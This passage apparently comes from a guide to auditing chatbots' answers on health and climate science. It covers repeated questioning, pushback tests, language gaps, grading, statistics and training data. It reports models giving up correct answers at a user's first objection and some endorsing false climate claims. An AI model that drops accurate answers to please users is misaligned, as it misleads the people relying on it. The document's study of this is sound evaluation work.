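| UNESCO–UCL: combined effect of two policies (three options) | 33.8% | 33.3% | 0.7% |

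A model can have a corrected score near zero without guessing at random. If each of the three possible answers about combined policies were correct equally often, a model that always replied "the same as the sum" would get a third of them right, the same score expected from random guessing. That model would have one consistent misconception, which its owner could correct, but it would be detectable only from the pattern of the model's answers.

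### Asking in closed and open form

Researchers can test chatbots with closed questions, such as "True or false: mRNA vaccines alter a person's DNA", or open ones, such as "What do mRNA vaccines do to my genes?" A computer can mark thousands of answers to closed questions overnight. But closed questions don't test for misleading emphasis, false balance or invented details, so a chatbot can pass a closed test and still write poor answers to open questions.

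In the *BMJ Open* audit, chatbots gave 40 highly problematic answers to open questions and 9 to closed ones, according to Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. They also gave more answers with no problem to closed questions (75) than to open ones (51). Ticong pointed out that open questions are closer to how people ask about their health.

The gap is large, but the form of the question may not explain all of it. Open prompts in the audit typically asked for a list of several items, and each item was another chance for error. An auditor could isolate the effect by putting the same claim to the chatbot in both forms. If the chatbot reliably marks the statement about DNA false but leaves the matter in doubt in an open answer, it can produce the fact, and the problem is how it composes answers.

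### Repeating the question

A chatbot picks each token partly by chance, so its answer to the same question can be right one time and wrong the next. The auditor should ask every question several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of answering a certain question correctly, independently each time. An auditor who asks once will most likely get a correct answer and miss the fact that one user in twenty gets a wrong one. If the auditor asks ten times, the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

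Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT each hypothesis ten times, with identical wording. Its answers were consistent for only about 73% of the hypotheses, and for some it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

Repeating a question also shows whether a chatbot refuses consistently. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini each question three times. Gemini sometimes refused once, twice or all three times. Reporting refusals separately is safer than excluding them or counting them as errors. Excluding them means a chatbot can score higher by declining difficult questions, while counting them as errors lowers its score even when it correctly refers someone to a pharmacist.

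*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests how reliably models answer 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without revealing its worst.

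GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 in *TheoPhysEval*, which is impressive because a typical problem in that set would take a world expert about a day or less. But that score measures the model's best performance, and someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together needs to know about its worst. Kelly and colleagues' figure may be too pessimistic for that purpose, because 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, which a typed question about medicines does not involve. An auditor can measure worst performance directly by counting a question as passed only if the chatbot answers every repetition and rewording correctly, and then publish that figure next to the ordinary average.

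Answers can change over days as well as between tries. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one case, most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated image of an aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave a correct answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. The error rate can't be calculated without the total number of answers, but the trial shows that audits of fast-moving topics need to date every answer and repeat the questions later.

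### Pushing back

An auditor should argue with chatbots, because users do. The UNESCO–UCL researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models with increasing force, first simply disagreeing, then claiming expertise, and finally citing fabricated evidence. For the vaccine question, an auditor could write "I don't think that's right", then "I'm a molecular biologist, and these vaccines do change DNA", and then describe a study that does not exist.

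Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reported that every model tested gave way on some answers. Some ended up endorsing false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection.

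For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly at first but only 57 by the end of the argument. Of the 33 correct answers lost, it would abandon about 26 after the user said only "I don't think that's right", and about seven after the false credentials and made-up studies. This is bad for users, who may voice a doubt without meaning to test the model. But it also means an auditor on a small budget can find most of the problem with a single mild objection. The weakness probably comes in large part from fine-tuning that rewards agreement.

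According to Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, the study scores each of the 33 models on climate knowledge but gives no results by model for the pushback test, and names only two of the 15 models tested, as examples. This is a significant gap, because a school can't use the pushback results to choose a chatbot, and an owner can't use them to find out whether its latest model has improved. The omission would matter little if all 15 models fell by between 31 and 35 points, because the differences between them would be small.

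Illingworth's own retest, published in December 2026, suggests that there is. It consisted of 27 conversations, nine each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same kinds of pressure. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by stating that the claim was still false. ChatGPT stopped stating this in five of its nine conversations, including four in which Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

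Nine conversations are too few for a precise estimate. Five out of nine is 56%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 81%. Claude and Gemini gave way in none of nine, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one in three. The conditions also differed, because Illingworth used the free version of ChatGPT without signing in, but used Claude and Gemini in incognito mode. In addition, a chatbot that stops calling a claim false has not necessarily endorsed it. The retest is best read as a reason to demand separate results for each model, and as evidence that one person can run a simple version of the test in an afternoon.

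A pushback test can also give a perfect score to a chatbot that never changes its answer, even when the user is right to correct it. The auditor therefore needs a matching set of conversations in which the chatbot's first answer is wrong and the user's objection is sound. Together, the two sets measure how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer, which should be low, and how often it accepts a valid correction, which should be high. If both rates are high, the chatbot is agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

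### Changing the language

The UNESCO–UCL team tested five of its models in 13 languages. They averaged 88.6% in English and did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The average was 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

The models answered 88.6% of questions correctly in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so their error rate was nearly twice as high in Swahili (21.7% compared with 11.4%). Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, noted that many speakers of the lower-scoring languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where communities are especially vulnerable to climate change. The models had less text in those languages to learn from, which is probably the main reason for the gap.

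An auditor who repeats this test should ask a fluent speaker to check each translated question, because a clumsy translation lowers a score just as a weak model does. Combining the language test with the pushback test needs particular care. If a model gives a wrong answer about sea level in Japanese after the user objects, it may have changed a correct answer under pressure, or it may have been wrong from the start. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a method for separating the two. The researchers first measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions in each language without any pressure. They then repeat each question in the same language with one of four types of pressure, including a challenge that offers no alternative answer. The baseline for each model in each language lets them distinguish sycophancy from a lack of knowledge.

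### Grading the answers

A computer can mark answers to closed questions, but answers to open questions need graders who know the subject. The graders should not know which chatbot wrote each answer, because someone who has read many articles about Grok's mistakes may find more of them in an answer labelled as Grok's. Chatbots also have recognisable habits of layout and tone, so the auditor should remove the formatting as well as the names, and shuffle the answers.

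More than one expert should grade each answer independently, and the auditor should report how well they agreed. Luck can inflate raw agreement, just as it can inflate a raw test score. If two graders each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers even if they grade at random. A statistic called kappa applies the correction for guessing to agreement between graders. If these two graders agree on 90% of answers, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. In the diabetes study, five reviewers graded the safety of 300 answers and reached a kappa of 0.874, which is high. Agreement that high rules out careless or arbitrary grading, but all five reviewers could still share a mistake.

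Researchers need to choose criteria as carefully as they choose graders. Whether an answer advises the user to see a doctor is easy to count, but an answer can do this and still contain bad advice. Ticong lists how many answers out of 50 included this recommendation for each chatbot in the *BMJ Open* audit: 44 for Gemini, 38 for DeepSeek, 37 for Grok, 32 for Meta AI and 28 for ChatGPT. Grok ranked third of the five, yet it gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict.

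A chatbot's tone is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The chatbots in the audit almost always wrote confidently, and they refused only two of the 250 questions. To measure calibration, a grader has to score an answer's confidence separately from its content. Scoring sources separately also helps, since no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

### Comparing one chatbot with another

Readers of an audit usually want to know which chatbot is best. The *BMJ Open* audit became known largely for its verdict on Grok, and the numbers behind that verdict need some untangling. BMJ Group's press release reported that 29 of Grok's 50 answers, or 58%, were highly problematic. That doesn't fit the paper's own statistics. All five chatbots together gave 49 highly problematic answers, so each would have given 9.8 if they were equally prone to them. Tiller and colleagues report a z-score of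 +2.07 for Grok. If x is Grok's count,

z = (x − 9.8) / √(9.8 × 0.80 × 0.804) = (x − 9.8) / 2.51

where 0.80 is the share of answers that came from other chatbots and 0.804 the share that were not highly problematic. A z-score of 2.07 gives x = 15. A count of 29 would have given a z-score of more than 7. The 29 is evidently Grok's total of somewhat and highly problematic answers combined.

On that combined measure, Grok had 29 problematic answers out of 50 (58%) and the other four chatbots had 95 out of 200 (47.5%). The gap is 10.5 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

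1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/50 + 0.475 × 0.525/200) ≈ 0.153

or about 15 points either way. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 26 points in the others' favour to 5 points in Grok's. This agrees with the paper's overall test, which found no significant difference in quality among the five chatbots (p = 0.566, where researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05).

For highly problematic answers alone, Grok had 15 out of 50 (30%) and the others had 34 out of 200 (17%). The gap is 13 points, and the paper gives p = 0.038, which narrowly passes the conventional threshold. The interval formula above gives a margin of 13.7 points, so the range just includes zero. Any of the five chatbots could also have stood out by luck. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The audit therefore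 offers some, but not strong, evidence that the Grok of February 2025 gave highly problematic answers more often than its rivals, and it can't be used to judge the Grok of today.

If two chatbots each fail about half the time, an auditor needs roughly 390 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points between their failure rates. Most of each chatbot's answers should be to different questions. Asking the same 50 questions eight times would produce 400 answers, but the result would still depend on which 50 questions the auditor picked. If both chatbots answer the same set of questions, the auditor can compare them question by question, which usually narrows the margin of error.

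More recent work suggests that the general problem has persisted beyond the models in the audit. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) reports that five chatbots all produced some potentially harmful content when asked 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. After correction for multiple comparisons, differences in safety between individual chatbots were not statistically significant. Accuracy, reliability and readability did differ significantly, and the researchers advise against reducing performance to one overall score. A buyer who sees a league table should therefore check what it ranks, because the most readable chatbot may not be the most accurate, and the table may not reliably show which is safest.

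### Finding the direction of the errors

To measure bias, the auditor has to classify each error by direction, as Just Facts did with falsehoods from the left and the right. For scientific questions, the natural directions are overstating and understating what the evidence supports.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot how confident scientists are in four statements and converts the IPCC's five confidence levels, from very low to very high, into the numbers 1 to 5. If the chatbot's answers differ from the IPCC's by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the average size of the error is 1 and the average with signs kept is 0, so the chatbot is inaccurate but not biased. If a second chatbot's answers all differ by +1, the average size of its error is also 1, so an ordinary accuracy score would be the same for both. But its signed average is +1, which shows that it consistently overstates scientists' confidence.

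Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, found that models frequently overestimated the impacts of climate change. The study took statements about those impacts from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report and compared the models' views with the panel's. This bias runs in the opposite direction from climate denial, which is the subject of much of the worry about chatbots and climate and is what the pushback test is meant to detect.

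The two findings are compatible. A model can exaggerate when nobody challenges it and shift to denial when a user objects, so an audit that looks for only one of these faults will miss the other. Such an audit may also mislead the chatbot's owner, because if it counts only answers that play down climate change, a model can score better by exaggerating the harm. Pairing each understated claim with an overstated one prevents this. For every claim like "warming will have no effect on harvests", the list should include one like "warming will end farming by 2050", and the chatbot should reject both.

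Tamang also found that the exaggeration grew when the models were assigned the role of a climate scientist. Deployers often assign such roles in a system prompt, expecting expert answers, so an audit should test the chatbot in the role it will play.

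## Finding which design choice caused an error

An audit can show that one chatbot gives worse answers than another, but not why. Suppose an auditor finds false balance in 15% of one company's answers about vaccines and in 5% of another's. The two companies trained their models on different text, fine-tuned them with different examples and raters, wrote different system prompts and use different search engines. Any of these differences, or several together, could account for the 10-point gap, and the audit can't separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding. Asking more questions would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't identify its cause.

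*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested each model with its company's own search tool, and it acknowledges that the result compares products rather than models in isolation. A buyer needs that comparison because a buyer gets the whole product, but an owner who wants to fix a fault needs to know which part to change.

Companies update their models many times a year, often without announcing it, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. If an auditor tests one chatbot in March and its rival in May, a difference between their answers may be due to an update made between the tests.

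### Do models take after their makers?

Research on the politics of language models shows how much can be learned by comparing products. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from American, Chinese, Russian, European and Middle Eastern organisations. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the work, as Dolan (2026) reported in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

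The researchers selected 3,991 political figures and asked each model to describe them in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They used prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", which didn't suggest that the answers would be checked for opinions. In a new conversation, they gave each description to the same model and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

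American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. The same model's ratings could also change when the researchers changed the language. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

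These results show an association between a model's answers and its maker, but they don't show that any maker intended it. A slant could come from the text available in a company's main language, the raters it hired, or the laws it works under. The American results show why it is risky to infer motives from ratings. Buyl and colleagues found that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. If Grok's ratings proved what xAI wanted, the similar ratings of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would prove that those companies wanted the same thing.

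The results also don't show how the regional differences arose. The researchers argue, reasonably, that the differences reflect design choices as well as the text that exists in each language. But those choices include both selecting the training data and fine-tuning, and the study can't separate their effects. The researchers say they did not try to identify causes because most makers disclose too little about how they built their models. The scores are also ambiguous because each model rated its own descriptions. A high score could mean that a model wrote a more positive description or that it rates descriptions more generously. Having one model rate all the descriptions would have separated these two explanations.

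The study is also about political evaluation, and there is no reference answer for how warmly to describe a politician. A model could describe an environmental activist admiringly and still be accurate about sea levels. The researchers suggest that a model's ideology may have limited effect in technical areas such as the empirical sciences.

### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled comparison avoids confounding by changing only one design choice. Outsiders can run several such comparisons through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets programmers send questions to a model from their own software. A tester can write the system prompt or leave it empty, and can often switch search on or off.

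A tester can measure the effect of an instruction by sending the same questions to the same model with and without it, as The New York Times did when it replayed old Grok instructions. The result may not match the effect of the system prompt in the public app, because the copies of system prompts in circulation can be incomplete or out of date. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, added such copies to API requests for five models. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% in the apps, but the average size of the accuracy gap between API and app barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The system prompts may therefore explain much of the apps' inconsistency, while something else accounts for most of the difference in accuracy.

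Testers can easily switch search on and off, but its effect depends on the search tool and the model. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions about fast-changing subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. But DuckDuckGo improved the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. A tester who reports the effect of search should therefore name both the search tool and the model.

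Switching search on may also only give a model the option to use it. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) scored answers to real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. With search available, GPT-5's average score fell from 73.8% to 72.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66.8% to 63.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. The models ran a search for more than 80% of the questions, but not all. The comparison measures the effect of offering search, which is the owner's decision, and will understate any benefit or harm from the searches themselves.

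The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate, because the tester also needs the model as it was beforehand. Some developers of *open-weight* models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, also release this earlier version. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used such before-and-after pairs to test whether fine-tuning makes a fact-checking model more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs. They attached invented social media profiles with randomly assigned occupations to claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated.

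Two of the models tested started from the same base, Meta's Llama 3.1. After Meta's own fine-tuning, the effect of the poster's job was almost unchanged. After fine-tuning with an open recipe called Tülu 3, the model leaned slightly further towards "false" when the poster was, for example, a line cook rather than an accountant. Since the base was the same, the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

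The shift was less than one percentage point, and fine-tuning slightly changes many of a model's responses. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore added details that can't affect whether a claim is true, such as the poster's star sign and favourite colour. In one test, fine-tuning changed the response to a favourite-colour emoji by about as much as the response to a job. They counted the job effect only where it was larger than the changes for these irrelevant details. In a second model, OLMo 2, they traced the change to the first stage of fine-tuning. They searched all 866,138 sample conversations used in that stage but could not find the ones responsible.

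This comparison also has practical limits. The tester needs a format that works even before fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions. AlDahoul and Zaki showed each model four worked examples and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Such a format is much harder to design for false balance, which appears only in longer answers. Outsiders can't run the comparison on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because they have no access to the earlier versions. Even developers of open models often release too little. Of the three models examined in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), only OLMo 3 came with its intermediate versions and fine-tuning data. Results from open models may not carry over to commercial ones. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested treated posters with lower-status jobs as less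 trustworthy.

Asking the same question in two languages keeps the owner and the model the same, but it doesn't isolate a single design choice. A question in Swahili draws on less of the training data than one in English, probably on fewer fine-tuning examples, and on different web pages if search is on. Switching search off removes only the difference in web pages.

Translation adds its own errors. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Average accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The study also compared machine translations with versions corrected by medical experts. The corrections moved scores up or down by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. The Zulu gap is far too large for translation errors to explain, but they could account for much of a gap the size of the Thai one.

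A chatbot's answers can differ between languages without being wrong. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that health systems and expectations of treatment vary between cultures. For example, countries give the first measles vaccine at different ages, so a chatbot could correctly give a different age in each language. Whether mRNA vaccines alter DNA is a better test question, because the answer is the same everywhere.

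A tester can study an update by asking the same questions before and after it. Some APIs offer dated snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. They also offer labels such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, where the owner can change the underlying model. Kirgis and colleagues ran simulated conversations about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience with gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025, and compared the results with another project's from August. In August, harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name was the same.

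Such a comparison shows when a change happened but not what caused it. Wang and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether a shift comes from a new model, revised instructions or some other component. Testing through the API narrows the possible causes because the app's usual system prompt is absent, but the owner may still add instructions that the tester can't see.

### When two choices interact

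Testing design choices one at a time can mislead if one choice's effect depends on another. A two-by-two test covers all four combinations of two choices. In this example, which uses invented figures, a tester asks a model about well-established scientific findings and counts the answers that contain false balance. The tester varies whether the system prompt includes the instruction "present both sides" and whether search is on.

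| Answers with false balance (invented figures) | Search off | Search on | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| "Present both sides" | 18% | 9% | −9 points |
| Effect of the instruction | +12 points | +5 points | |

The instruction raises the rate of false balance by 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points with search off and by 9 − 4 = 5 points with search on. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 5 − 12 = −7 points. If the effects of the instruction and search simply added up, the model would show false balance in 6 + 12 − 2 = 16% of answers with both, but it does so in only 9%. Perhaps the pages it retrieves state the scientific consensus plainly, which makes it less likely to invent a debate. The tester could check this by reading the answers and the pages they cite.

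The example also shows why the gap between two products can't be divided neatly into causes. Suppose one company's chatbot has the instruction but no search, while its rival's has search but no instruction. Their rates are 18% and 4%, a gap of 14 points. The first company could cut its rate by 12 points by deleting the instruction, or by 9 points by adding search. These cuts add up to 21 points, more than the whole gap, so there is no single figure for how much of the gap is due to the instruction. The company can still give a single figure for the effect of deleting the instruction, which is more useful for it to know.

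Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data, because it combines the chance variation in four figures. With 200 answers in each cell, all to different questions, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is

1.96 × √((0.06 × 0.94 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.91)/200) ≈ 0.079

or about 8 points either way, so an interaction of −7 could be chance. The 12-point effect of the instruction has a margin of only about 6 points and would stand out clearly. The tester would need roughly 520 answers per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

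### The programmers' version and the public app

The greatest weakness of testing chatbots through an API is that most people use the app, which may behave differently. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to the app and API versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better on a sycophancy test through the API than in the app, so a tester who used only the API would have badly underestimated how often it sided with app users. The researchers could not confirm that each app and its API ran the same model, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

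For health questions, the gap between the app and the API seems to affect the form of an answer more than its medical content. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to OpenAI's models through both, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the medical concepts in an app answer and an API answer overlapped by about 62%, compared with 65% for two answers both from the app or both from the API. With GPT-5.4, which had search on, the cited web pages overlapped by only 11% between the app and the API, compared with 17% to 18% within either one. Using the API is therefore riskier for testing which sources a chatbot relies on than for testing its medical content.

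The gap between app and API answers can differ between model versions, so testers can't measure it once and correct for it. Pu and colleagues found that answers in the app were easier to read than those from the API for GPT-5.3, but harder to read for GPT-5.4.

The gap can even distort the measured effect of another design choice. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, ran a real two-by-two test on GPT-5.3, using the app and the API with search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the results were:

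| Accuracy on SafetyBench | Search off | Search on | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 88.5% | 80.6% | −7.9 points |
| App | 85.9% | 84.4% | −1.5 points |

Search reduced accuracy five times as much through the API as in the app, so the API was more accurate than the app without search but less accurate with it. A company that relied on the API results might have removed search from its app, where it did little harm on these questions.

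Testers should therefore repeat at least a sample of their questions in the app. They can sometimes compare answers with and without search entirely in the app. Wang and colleagues could turn search off in ChatGPT and Claude, but not in Gemini. Users can't remove the app's system prompt, so outsiders can at most show that a suspected instruction produces the same error at a similar rate through the API. Only the owner can delete the instruction from the app and see whether the error goes away.

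## Choosing the training data

Testers can quickly add or remove an instruction, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT on different text to test the effect. Evidence about training data has to come from smaller open models, patterns in commercial models' mistakes, and owners' disclosures. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gave short descriptions on a European Union template. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which makes Grok.) Each company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names broad types of sources, but neither company gives the amount from any type.

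### From the web to the training set

An owner starts by gathering text. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and its own crawler, a program that finds and copies web pages. From about 2018 to December 2025, the crawler covered academic and patent repositories, government sites and community sites, among others. SpaceXAI also uses posts from X, the social network on which Grok runs. The higher the ratio of posts to scientific papers in the training data, the more likely the model is to repeat what people on X write about vaccines and genes, unless later training corrects this.

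Scientific papers are harder to collect than posts. OpenAI says it designed its crawler to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may copy from a website, and did not design it to get around paywalls. According to BMJ Group, chatbots can typically draw only on openly available papers, which make up 30–50% of published studies. The abstracts of the others are usually free, so a model may be trained on a trial's main result but not on the discussion of its limitations. This probably makes the model more likely to overgeneralise.

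Owners can fill some of the gap by paying for access. SpaceXAI reports commercial licences for text and images, and OpenAI describes partnerships that can include non-public archives, but neither company names a scientific publisher. Sites that block crawlers can also change the mix of training text in ways the owner didn't choose. If careful medical sites block crawlers and supplement sellers allow them, the sellers' share of the nutrition text goes up.

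Next the owner filters the text. Software typically removes spam and near-identical copies. Then a *classifier*, a small program trained on examples of good and bad pages, scores each remaining page, and the owner keeps those above a cut-off. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss whether mRNA vaccines change DNA, and 300 of them wrongly claim that they do. If the filter keeps 60% of the correct pages and 20% of the false ones, 420 correct and 60 false pages remain, so the false share falls from 30% to 12.5%. But these classifiers score pages largely on style. If the false pages are polished articles with footnotes, the filter might keep 60% of those too, and their share would stay at 30%.

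When a company removes duplicate pages from its training data, it keeps only one copy of a rumour that 500 sites have pasted, but also only one copy of a health agency's statement that 500 clinics have reposted.

The owner then decides how many times the model goes through each source. If source *i* has *n* tokens and the model reads it *w* times, its share of the training is

shareᵢ = wᵢnᵢ / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …)

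For example, an owner might have 10 trillion tokens of general web text and 50 billion tokens of scientific reviews. With one pass through each, the reviews make up 0.05/10.05, or 0.5%, of the training. Four passes through the reviews raise their share to 0.2/10.2, or 2%. Extra passes are an easy way to strengthen the scientific consensus in a model's answers, but they also strengthen the reviews' mistakes. Too many passes also lead a model to memorise wording.

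OpenAI gives February 2026 as the latest date for GPT-5.5's training data. SpaceXAI gives June 2026 for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, though SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the data in that model's first stage of training. A finding published before the cutoff can still have little effect on a model's answers. If a health agency changed a vaccine's dose in December 2025, data with a January 2026 cutoff would contain years of pages with the old dose and a few weeks of pages with the new one. The model might well keep giving the old dose.

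Finally, the owner can add *synthetic data*, text that other models write for training. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 for this and SpaceXAI used Grok 4.3, along with other models. Both companies say they do this partly to add material in subjects and languages where text is scarce, which could help someone who asks a question in Swahili about drought. But the new model may also learn the older models' errors. Tamang found that models often overestimated the impacts of climate change, and a model that does so could write thousands of training examples containing the same error.

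### Plentiful text and consistent text

Training moves a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training text. If 95 of every 100 passages that raise a question answer "no", the model will tend to give "no" a probability near 0.95. If only three passages raise the question, they barely change the model's probabilities, and its answer will follow the pattern of similar questions instead. If thousands of passages raise it but split evenly between "yes" and "no", the model is about equally likely to give either answer. Models should therefore do best on subjects where the literature is large and consistent.

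The *BMJ Open* audit fits this explanation. The chatbots it tested did best on vaccines and cancer and badly on nutrition, a topic with plenty of text but much of it conflicting. But the auditors wrote separate questions for each topic, so some sets may have been harder than others.

A test within one field reduces that problem. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from early 2025, on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. The average score was 90.5% for the influenza vaccine and 76.4% for the dengue vaccine, which far fewer people are offered or write about.

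The amount of text can't fully explain the scores, though, and its consistency seems to matter at least as much. The models scored 89.5% on hepatitis A, but only 85.3% on COVID-19 vaccines, which must be among the most discussed in history, and 77.7% on pneumococcal vaccines, which are routine for children in many countries. Advice on COVID-19 vaccination changed repeatedly, and advice on pneumococcal vaccination depends on the product, the patient's age and earlier doses.

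The scores by type of question are consistent with this. The models correctly answered 93.0% of questions about misconceptions and 82.5% of questions about doses and recommendations. The web contains many vaccine myths but also many corrections, which nearly all agree, whereas doses vary by age and country.

The researchers also classified 150 wrong answers. In 49% of them, the model made a broad statement without the limits that applied to the particular vaccine. In another case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over when the schedule required three. These are the errors to expect when a model has learned from little text about a specific vaccine and uses a general pattern instead. But nobody counted the pages about each vaccine in the models' training data, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

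More recent chatbots can score highly on well-documented questions. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski asked four chatbots 90 questions from a government information website (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). The scores ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini.

### Why scores differ between languages

OpenAI and SpaceXAI both describe their training text as having "strong English coverage" and substantial amounts in the EU's official languages. An obvious prediction is that models will do worse in languages with less text. At first sight the vaccine test confirms it:

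| Correct answers | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models and ways of asking | 86.0% | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| Average when asked without examples or step-by-step reasoning | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.1% | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| Grok-3 | 90.1% | 81.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4% | 81.6% | 45.5% |

The Spanish gap disappears in the second row. The overall Spanish average is low because scores fell to 70.6% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. A shortage of Spanish text would not produce that pattern. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap between English and Chinese shrinks from six points to three.

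The questions also differed between languages. When the researchers matched 100 questions across all three languages, they found no significant difference between English and Chinese for the two models they tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The few mismatches mostly concerned safety and doses.

The owner's choice of languages may matter. Three of the four models from Chinese companies scored slightly higher in Chinese than in English, while Grok-3 scored 18 points lower in Chinese. But Claude 3 Opus, an American model, also did better in Chinese. Both languages have an enormous amount of text online, so this is a weak test of how a shortage of text affects a model's answers.

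The Swahili gap in the UNESCO–UCL study is a better example, as is the much larger Zulu gap in *HealMed*. In such languages, other problems probably add to the general shortage of text. Researchers publish mostly in English, so an especially small share of the text is scientific. A filter trained on English pages may throw out good Swahili ones. The software that cuts text into tokens usually breaks Swahili words into more pieces than English ones, so a million tokens cover less material.

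Models can carry some facts over from English, which limits the damage for facts that are the same everywhere, such as how the greenhouse effect works. Local facts, such as which vaccines a Kenyan clinic gives, may hardly appear in the English text. An owner could license or commission Swahili material, repeat it more often in training, and have Swahili speakers check the filter.

### July temperatures around the world

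Temperature is a good test of the explanation because every place has a correct value and people write about some places far more than others. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models without search access for the average July air temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on a grid covering most of the world's land. They asked each question ten times, averaged the replies, and compared the averages with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a computer model.

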